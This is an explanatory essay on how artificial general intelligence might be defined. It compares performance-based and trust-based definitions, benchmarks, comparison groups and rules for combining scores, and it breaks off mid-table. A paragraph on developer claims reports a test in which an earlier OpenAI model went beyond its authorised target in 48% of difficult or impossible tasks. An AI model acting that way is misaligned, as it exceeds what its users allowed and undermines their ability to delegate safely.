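# Defining artificial general intelligence: matching humans at digital tasks or being trusted to act alone when the stakes are high

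## What must a definition of AGI specify?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad ability at or above human level. How broad the ability must be and which human level counts are open questions. As Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, AGI has long been the goal of many AI researchers, but they have no universally accepted definition of it.

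In September 2026, prominent figures in AI disagreed publicly about whether AGI had arrived. On 3 September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began releasing a model called GPT-6 Astra. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, replied that he was confident Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

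All of them were talking about the same model, and hardly anyone disputed its test scores, but they held it to different standards or did not state one. Huang had told a podcaster in March that AGI meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company. His September post did not mention that test, as Roytburg (2026) noticed in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. The AI researcher Gary Marcus complained in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

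An operational definition, which states what to observe or measure to decide whether a term applies, would at least show where people disagree about AGI. There are two main kinds for AGI. A performance definition counts a system as AGI when its results on a range of tasks match those of a stated group of humans. A trust-based definition instead requires that people would be justified in letting the system act alone on tasks with grave consequences, such as surgery.

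### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war. Gubrud feared that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would set off an arms race. He used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", such as managing a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, or planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people at the work.

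Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who spread the phrase, heard of Gubrud's paper only years later. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls asking friends for a better title for a book on broadly capable AI that he was editing with Cassio Pennachin, because he thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The term "strong AI" already existed, but it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel dates the exchange to about 2002, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001.

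The book's definition is mostly about breadth. It describes an AGI as a system that has some self-understanding and autonomous self-control, solves varied problems in varied contexts, and learns to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. The definition doesn't mention human performance, so a versatile system well below human level could qualify. This emphasis on breadth fits the reason researchers took up the term. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that they were reacting to projects like Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov and could do nothing else. They wanted to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable machines.

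Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the idea of generality has since fused with the idea of superhuman intelligence. A system can have one without the other. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but could be given almost any kind of request. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes that AGI arrived with those models, as he and Peter Norvig argued in 2023. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Gubrud, however, included the human brain in his definition from the start, so the meaning did not simply shift from generality to superhuman intelligence.

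Common definitions of AGI also dropped physical work, as robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs. According to Mitchell, the definitions narrowed first to cognitive tasks and then to tasks a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. The physical work in Gubrud's mine would no longer count, though some of the mine's paperwork would. A "digital task" is one that a person can do entirely through a computer.

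### The five choices

OpenAI has sometimes described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, responded in Information Age by asking which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions and using what tools. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that short definitions hide parameters like these, and that the hidden parameters largely determine whether a system counts as AGI. A definition must specify five parameters: the tasks, the humans, the success rate, the conditions and the judge.

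OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR's *AGI* quotes this alongside several competing definitions.

A definition of AGI must specify which tasks a system has to be able to do. "Most" could mean most occupations, most working hours or most wages, and the charter's phrase leaves it unclear whether physical work such as plumbing counts. Johnson adds that economic value depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If she is right, a change in wages could change whether a system counts as AGI, even if the system stays the same. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, limits its working definition to the vast majority of non-physical work, including complex projects that last months. Huang's billion-dollar company is a single large task.

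The charter names only "humans" as the comparison group, METR uses experts, and a widely cited standard that Roytburg mentions uses the "well-educated adult". Even people who measure human performance have to decide whom to count. They usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems and people can attempt the same thing. The benchmark in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. About 500 members of the public played them, and for each level ARC Prize took the median number of moves among the players who completed it. That figure excludes players who got stuck, so it probably describes someone slightly better at the games than the median player.

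The word "outperform" doesn't specify a success rate. Burnell and colleagues warn that an AI system's results can vary wildly across repeated attempts at the same task, especially when the task has many steps. So a definition needs to state whether one success in ten tries is enough, or nine, or 999 in a thousand. The required rate matters more for long tasks. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing a hundred steps without an error is about 37% (0.99^100).

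Test conditions can affect a score as much as the model does. One such condition is the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions while it works. In ARC Prize's standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the reasoning effort the testers selected. Its best score rose to 99.9% in a harness that also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize uses the first harness to compare models through an identical minimal interface, and the second to measure how well a model does with features its maker designed. Both are reasonable things to measure, but a definition with a pass mark of, say, 90% has to specify which one it uses.

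The conditions should also include supervision, because a person who restarts a stalled system or steers it away from a mistake contributes to the result. The charter touches on this with "highly autonomous" but doesn't specify how autonomous.

Someone must then decide whether a system meets the definition, and the charter does not say who. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, Brockman personally believed that AGI had been reached but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Astra scored almost perfectly on ARC Prize's benchmark, but ARC Prize declined to call it AGI, having announced in advance that such a score would not be proof. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial reason to declare success, since Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. Aguilera Briones sensibly argues that a criterion is not made false by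 its author profiting from the verdict, but that it is suspect as a public standard, much as a safety rule would be if the firm it regulates had written it.

### Capability, reliability, autonomy and trust

Success rate, supervision and the choice of judge are easy to confuse, but a workplace example helps to separate them. A new payroll clerk might pay everyone the right amount in her first month, with the manual open and a colleague at the next desk. That would show capability, which is what a person or system can do at least sometimes and under favourable conditions.

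Her manager still does not know how she will do in the month when the tax rates change and the colleague is on holiday. Reliability covers both how often she succeeds across repetitions and changed conditions and how bad her failures are. Misspelling a name on a payslip and leaving a company's staff unpaid before Christmas each count as one error, but no manager would consider them equally serious.

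An employee's autonomy is how far she acts without anyone directing or checking each step. It depends partly on her manager, who could give her sole control of the bank account on her first morning. That would give her a great deal of autonomy without making her any more reliable. Trust is the manager's willingness to depend on her, and trustworthiness is whatever about her justifies that willingness. Managers can misjudge trustworthiness, leaving careless people alone with the accounts or closely supervising careful ones for years.

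Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. He told Roytburg that it did the job, but that he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours". One anecdote can't establish a failure rate, but a test that recorded only whether the playlists arrived would have marked this a complete success despite the supervision it needed.

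Burnell and colleagues similarly distinguish what a system can do from what it will tend to do. Its tendencies include its willingness to take risks and its alignment with human values. They expect these to affect how safe and reliable the system is, but leave a full account of them outside their framework. Developers make separate claims about such tendencies. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI tells users that they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence", and cites a test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in 0%. This result bears on trustworthiness in a way that a puzzle score does not, but it comes from OpenAI's own test of its own product.

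### Two definitions, filled in

Burnell and colleagues supply nearly everything a performance definition needs. They divide human cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. People and systems take the same tests for each faculty, and the system's results are compared with the distribution of human scores. They do not set a pass mark for AGI. The obvious candidate is a profile they describe in which the system beats the human median in all ten faculties, so that strong reasoning cannot make up for a poor memory.

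The trust-based definition has no standard written version. Informally, a system is AGI if you could reasonably let it perform surgery, or take a drug through development, with nobody checking its work. The entries in the right-hand column below complete this definition in the most natural way.

| Choice | Performance, after Burnell and colleagues | Trust, in the informal version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Unpublished tests of ten cognitive faculties | Work in which mistakes are grave, such as surgery or drug development |
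| Humans | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education | Professionals who already do that work unsupervised |
| Success rate | A score above the human median in every faculty | Failures rare and mild enough to justify removing the human check; no agreed figure |
| Conditions | Same instructions, answer format and tools for people and system | Real cases, with nobody directing or checking each step |
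| Judge | An independent third party that audits tasks and results | Those who answer for the harm, such as a hospital or a regulator |

The required success rates are of different kinds. To beat the median, a system only has to do better than half the people in the sample, so it could pass a hard test with many wrong answers. The median adult cannot perform surgery, so a system that operates on patients has to be compared with surgeons instead. It has to be about as safe as a surgeon, and someone has to set a numerical limit on how much less safe it can be.

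Neither definition is ready to use. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues judged existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so nobody could yet have run their protocol in full. The trust-based definition must require justified trust across many kinds of work, but it does not yet say how many. Trust in one kind is not enough, because people rely on pocket calculators without checking the sums, and nobody thinks calculators are generally intelligent. This definition also brings back physical tasks, which the term had stopped covering. Surgery is physical, while drug development combines digital tasks, such as choosing a molecule and designing a trial, with physical ones, such as running the laboratory and treating the volunteers. Whether a system without a body could ever meet the definition depends on which of these tasks it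 has to do itself.

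## Which tasks count, and how are the results combined?

Performance definitions take their tasks either from the jobs people do or from the mental abilities psychologists test. Testers then have to combine many results into one verdict, and the same system can pass or fail depending on how they do it.

### Tasks taken from work

OpenAI's charter counts "economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the definition in April 2018, when the charter was new, and it was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. By then, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had published new principles that focus less on AGI and more on the present, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

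An advantage of the charter's wording is that the labour market supplies the tasks, so nobody needs a theory of intelligence to list them. But the list keeps changing. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that a tester would need an ever-growing set of benchmarks, and they reject the definition as impossible to assess. That seems too strong, because a tester could sample current jobs, as pollsters sample voters, as long as someone updated the sample when jobs changed.

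A bigger problem is that a system could fail completely at 40% of valuable work and still meet the charter's threshold of "most", even if all the failures came from one missing ability, such as remembering last week's meeting. The charter's definition also covers "systems" in the plural, so a thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one job, would arguably count. Few people would call that collection a general intelligence, though its effect on employment might be much the same.

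Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". This wording allows far fewer gaps than "most" would, and it includes tasks nobody pays for, such as following the plot of a film. But "humans can do" could mean what a typical adult can do or anything any human has ever done, and the second reading includes world-championship chess.

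The computer scientist Andrew Ng prefers a procedure to a list of tasks. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that works like this:

1. The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom.
2. A judge designs a work assignment that lasts several days and does not reveal it in advance.
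3. The subject may first go through training, for example as a call-centre operator.
4. The subject then does the job, in this case taking calls, and gets feedback along the way.
5. The system passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a judge who chats with it by text cannot tell it from a person. Ng thinks this rewards the wrong thing. In the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran Turing's test, programs needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. He keeps the judge's freedom to ask for anything, because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any published test set, and they can't do that for a job they haven't heard of. The training period is also a good idea, since it tests whether the system can learn on the job.

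Ng does not say how many jobs a system must do, and the result depends heavily on the number. Suppose a system can do half of all computer-based jobs. If the judge picks one job at random, the system passes half the time. If it must do ten randomly chosen jobs, it passes about once in a thousand attempts, but a system that can do 95% of jobs also fails four times in ten. Ng would be glad to see every current system fail, because he thinks hype about AGI misleads students choosing a field and executives choosing investments. A judge who shared that hope could make the test stricter still by looking for weak spots, and could probably find a job that any given system or person would fail.

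### Tasks taken from psychology

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ignore jobs and require an AGI to have at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They don't want to confuse intelligence with economic value, since a narrow technology like the iPhone can earn billions. (A defender of the charter could reply that the iPhone doesn't outperform humans at most work.)

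"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Over more than a century, psychologists gave people many different mental tests and used factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The theory arranges the results in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning below it, and narrow abilities such as induction within each broad one. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this theory, explicitly or implicitly.

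Hendrycks and colleagues split ten broad domains into narrow abilities and described tasks for each, with examples, adapting tests that psychologists use on people. They did not assemble a fixed dataset. Instead, anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This should keep the definition from going out of date, but it also means two graders can reach different scores for the same system, which they accept. Graders should also try reworded questions, because AI companies sometimes train on material very close to a known test.

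They applied the tests to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each domain is worth ten points.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
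| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film shown last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
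| Speed | Copy text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and none in storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the memory failure to amnesia, because the model has to relearn the context in every interaction.

These scores are out of date. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although much stronger models had come out since. In October 2025, they had thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but the page has no newer score to check this against.

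Hendrycks and colleagues give the ten domains equal weight to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Even with equal weights, the total depends on where they draw the lines between domains. They count working memory, memory storage and memory retrieval as three separate domains. If they had treated these as one domain and averaged the resulting eight, GPT-5 would have scored about 65% instead of 57% with the same answers.

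Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide intelligence differently, into ten faculties. Their taxonomy draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as intelligence testing, and it builds on Levels of AGI, DeepMind's 2023 scale of stages toward general intelligence. Eight of the faculties are basic building blocks, while problem solving and social cognition each require several of the others at once. Mathematics is not a separate faculty. Social cognition is, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, two points out of a hundred and spread other social skills across their domains. Burnell and colleagues exclude speed from the faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would still measure it separately.

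In their protocol, people and systems take the same tests, which should vary in format and difficulty because a quirk of one format can inflate or depress a score. Testers then calculate what percentage of the human sample the system outperforms in each faculty and report the ten percentages as a profile. A score of 90 would mean the system did better than 90% of people, whereas in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme it would mean the system earned 90% of the marks. The profile should also show how uncertain each figure is, because a task may be badly written or measure the wrong faculty.

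The two groups also disagree about workarounds. A language model can make up for poor long-term memory by rereading a huge amount of text at the start of each session, or for unreliable recall by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and think they hide real gaps, partly because rereading takes too much computation when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. But it is hard to say what counts as a workaround. A model that writes out its intermediate steps is also using a strength to cover a weakness, as is a person who writes a shopping list to avoid forgetting items.

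Burnell and colleagues instead care about what a system accomplishes, not how, and would test the whole system with its built-in tools. They acknowledge that if a system can look up historical events online, a test of its memory for history only measures how well it searches. They leave such cases to the designers of each test. A system with a good digital notebook might therefore do well on memory under their protocol but score close to zero on storage under the other.

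### Why the rule for combining scores matters

Suppose the pass mark for AGI is 80, and a system scores 90 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. It passes if its scores are averaged, which gives 81, but fails if its lowest score is used, which gives 0. A system that scores 81 in every domain has the same average and passes under both rules.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total score of 90% but 0% for memory storage would be "functionally impaired", and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total. But the profile cannot settle whether a system is an AGI unless people also agree on how to read it.

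Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the ordinary average with measures that punish weak domains. Fourati argues that human abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that the weakest part of a complex machine often limits the whole. Strength in one domain should therefore compensate only partly for weakness in another. The generalised mean makes the degree of compensation adjustable. For scores s₁ to sₙ it is

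M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls toward minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Low scores pull the result down more as p decreases. When p is negative, this is because a small number raised to a negative power becomes large and dominates the sum.

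| Scores in ten domains | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 in nine, 0 in one | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 in nine, 30 in one | 84 | 81 | 75 | 30 |
| 81 in all ten | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |

Raising the worst domain's score from 0 to 30 adds only three points to the average, but it takes the geometric mean from 0 to 81. A developer can raise the average by improving whichever domain is easiest to improve, but can't raise the geometric mean without first improving the domain that scored zero.

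Fourati averages M(p) over values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%. The ordinary averages in the same comparison are 27% and 58%, though Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 a total of 57%. GPT-5 therefore looks much further from AGI on the stricter measure, but its progress since GPT-4 also looks larger, because the score more than triples instead of roughly doubling.

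The exact figures aren't very reliable. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero. Fourati reports 16% for GPT-5 because the calculation replaces every zero with one-millionth of a full score. Using one-hundredth instead would give about 39%. No memory test can distinguish one-millionth of human ability from one-hundredth, so the result depends mostly on which value is chosen to replace zero.

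Fourati's main outside evidence is that versions of GPT-5 scored roughly 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because the scores depend on how hard the designers made the puzzles, and easier puzzles would have produced scores that matched the ordinary average.

Anyone using a strict rule must also decide whether to apply it to the narrower skills that make up each ability. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is an average over five such skills, and it scored zero on one of them, inferring a rule from feedback. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean would reduce the 70% to 19%, and an unweighted one to about 5%. If testers divide abilities finely enough, almost anyone will score zero on something. For example, a physicist might be unable to judge simple musical patterns, which is one of the narrow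 skills, and still be generally intelligent.

Burnell and colleagues avoid a single total, but a requirement to beat the human median in all ten faculties still makes the result depend on the weakest one. Most people would fail such a test. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten (0.5^10). People who do well in one ability tend to do well in others, so the true share is larger, but it is still below half unless the same people are above the median in every faculty. A system that passed would be more evenly capable than most of the people it is compared with.

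The rule for combining scores makes no difference if a system needs full marks in every domain, because an average of 100% requires every score to be 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues set their threshold for AGI at 100%, so Fourati's objection affects their statements about how far away AGI is but not their final criterion. But most disputes are about systems that have not got full marks, and the claim that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI relies on the ordinary average.

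Whether one strength can replace another is partly an empirical question. Fourati's evidence comes from human minds and engineered systems in general, but a language model that rereads its notes may need less lasting memory than a person does. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some things most people can do, but they admit that researchers still need to show how each faculty affects real tasks. If systems with no lasting memory proved able to run month-long projects well, a zero for storage should count for much less.

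### Leaving out physical work

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". This fits how people think about human intelligence, since someone who becomes paralysed doesn't become less intelligent. Ng's test subject is a remote worker, and the word "cognitive" in Hassabis's definition seems to exclude physical tasks too.

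Goldfeder and colleagues criticise Hassabis's definition for leaving out tasks like walking. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers are worse at things people find easiest, such as moving around, than at things people find hard, such as playing chess. They think people find movement easy because their ancestors needed it to survive. If so, crossing a cluttered room may require a lot of mental work that we don't notice, and a test restricted to the mind should include some of that work.

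Current tests cover physical skills only a little. One question from Hendrycks and colleagues shows pictures and asks which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, so the system has to understand the movement but not perform it. Burnell and colleagues go further and list control of a body or robot alongside speech, text and computer actions in their faculty of generation. They don't say whether a system without a body would fail. If testers simply averaged the tasks within that faculty, a system could make up for its lack of physical control with fluent speech.

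Those who want plumbing to count could use the term "Replacement AI", which Hendrycks and colleagues reserve for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Under their definitions, AGI could arrive while plumbers still had plenty of work. This could also happen under the charter's definition, as long as plumbing and everything else the system couldn't do made up less than half of valuable work.

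### Is human intelligence general?

All these definitions assume that human ability is a sensible model of generality. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, reject that assumption. They think people call humans general for two reasons. One is that an educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as plan, reason abstractly and understand what they see. The other is that people can specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. They consider both arguments circular, because anyone who defines generality by what humans can do will find that humans are general.

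Their best example is Magnus Carlsen, who is often considered the greatest chess player ever, yet it is not especially difficult to write a program that beats him. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and only think otherwise because we compare ourselves with each other. Humans also can't navigate by echoes as bats do. They argue that we are good at what evolution prepared us for, and that we feel general because we don't notice the tasks we can't do.

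Hassabis objected publicly when LeCun made this argument in December 2025, and Elon Musk took his side. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis thinks LeCun is confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis claims only that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. He also accepted that any finite system is limited in practice because no single learning method works best on every possible problem (the "no free lunch" theorem). Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

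Both sides could be right, because they are counting different problems. Most of the possible problems in Goldfeder and colleagues' argument have no pattern to learn and are of no use to anyone. Humans cope with a very wide range of the problems they encounter. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports a similar reply from many researchers in AI and neuroscience, who say that humans can be generalists without being the best at everything, especially compared with a calculator. This seems a better way to use the word "general", because nothing finite could be competent at every possible problem.

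The objection to the performance definitions is mostly about the name. Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and they call the definitions of Hassabis and of Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because they describe human-sized ability as "general". Hendrycks and colleagues could rename their target "human-level cognitive breadth" without changing any question or score. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that names matter when they describe the goal of a whole field, and that imitating humans is too narrow a goal. They may be right about what researchers should build, but that does not make the ten-domain test a bad measure of human-level breadth.

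Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns, which has something in common with Ng's training period and with the memory-storage domain on which GPT-5 scored zero. But testers would still have to choose which tasks to time, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful. The testers would also have to decide how to combine the times. If a system learns nine jobs in an hour each and never learns the tenth, its median learning time is one hour but its average is infinite.

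## Which humans should the system be compared with?

A program that writes better code than 95% of adults may still be worse than most programmers, because most adults can't write code at all. "Human-level" therefore means little without a specified comparison group. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) goes further and dismisses human-level intelligence as "a sociological comparison", since people differ in ability, culture, schooling and the tools they have. This objection is fair when the phrase is used without qualification, but much weaker against a test with a stated sample of people, set tasks, and limits on time and tools. Majumdar would also define AGI relative to a set of tasks and a budget of resources.

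### DeepMind's levels

The best-known attempt to specify the humans comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and on generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it can do that well. (They grade autonomy separately.)

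| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | None yet |
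| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet |

The September 2025 revision renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". A general system at Level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence. General systems were rated in 2023, and the revision still listed none above Emerging.

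A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In 2023, Morris and colleagues judged chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated the chatbots Emerging overall. They suggested that developers publish these varying levels in each model's documentation.

"Levels of AGI" also places other people's definitions on its scale. It matches many of them most closely to Competent AGI, but places the definition in OpenAI's charter nearer to Exceptional AGI. That seems too high for the charter. An employer could replace an average worker with a system that was equally good and cheaper, and even the charter's "outperform humans" doesn't obviously mean outperforming 99% of skilled humans.

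The scale has five grades of performance above Level 0, but only two of generality, narrow and general. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or say exactly what share of them a general system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in steps, one of which requires an agent to work across most human cognitive domains. Aguilera Briones says the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. For example, there is no general rule for who counts as skilled.

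### Skilled adults and all adults

From the Competent level upwards, the percentiles are calculated only among adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction matters much more for rare skills than for common ones. If a share s of adults have a skill, and everyone without it does worse than everyone with it, then a system that outperforms a share p of the skilled adults outperforms 1 − s(1 − p) of all adults.

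| Adults who have the skill | Competent system outperforms | Expert system outperforms | Exceptional system outperforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% of all adults | 91% | 99.1% |
| 10% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

If one adult in a hundred can do something, a merely Competent system does it better than 99.5% of adults.

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) drops the word "skilled" when it restates the thresholds as the portion of "people" a system outperforms, with competent at more than 50%. In a country where most adults can't play chess, a program that could do little more than make legal moves would then count as competent at chess. Morris and colleagues make a similar slip when they rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its images are better than "most people are able to draw". Their own rule would compare it with people who have learned to draw.

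The choice of tasks can also affect whether "Competent AGI" describes a fairly ordinary person or someone who has never existed. Morris and colleagues write that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, it is enough to find tasks that "people can typically do" and the system cannot. If the benchmark contains only tasks like these, nearly everyone has the skills, and the Competent level is close to the median of all adults. If it also includes a lot of surgery planning, tax law and translation from Korean, no human is Competent at most of it, and a typical adult would be Emerging at nearly everything.

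### From the typical person to a team of experts

Shane Legg, who worked on the DeepMind scale, also uses a lower bar. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg's "minimal AGI" is an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. His "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so his forecast for AGI shifts by that much depending on which humans the system is compared with.

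Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues both compare systems with educated adults, a slightly more demanding group than people in general. Burnell and colleagues justify this choice by saying that real situations require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood, and often through formal education. They also describe a much stronger result than beating the median: reaching the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. A system that did this would match almost anyone in the sample at everything, but they would still want to examine it further because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

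When the task is a job, the comparison group for the Competent level is roughly working professionals. The Expert level requires a system to match the top tenth of them, a standard that at least one panel of forecasters also uses.

Demis Hassabis has proposed comparing the system with one exceptional person, Einstein. According to The News' *New AGI benchmark*, his "Einstein test" would train a system with a knowledge cut-off of 1911 and check whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This is a good test of scientific creativity, because the system couldn't have read the answer. But nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it, and it is a poor test of breadth, because a system that knew only physics might pass.

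The highest standard combines the abilities of many people. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines full AGI as a system that can perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. It concedes that no individual human has this kind of intelligence, only large groups of experts taken together, and invites readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know of combined into one person. The essay also describes a lower tier, "human-competitive" AI, which its text sets at the level of a typical professional and its table sets at the average human level, two very different standards for a task like bookkeeping.

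The AI Futures group, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has a similar category for systems at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, the group defines superintelligence as a system whose gap over the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Percentiles can't express this because they stop at 100, so testers would need another scale to measure the gaps. This is easy for chess, which has numerical ratings, but hard for running a company.

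### How many people would pass?

Only one person in 1,024 would beat the median in all of ten unrelated skills. That share would be much smaller if the bar were higher, and much larger if people who are good at one of the skills tend to be good at the others.

| Requirement | If the skills are independent | If every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
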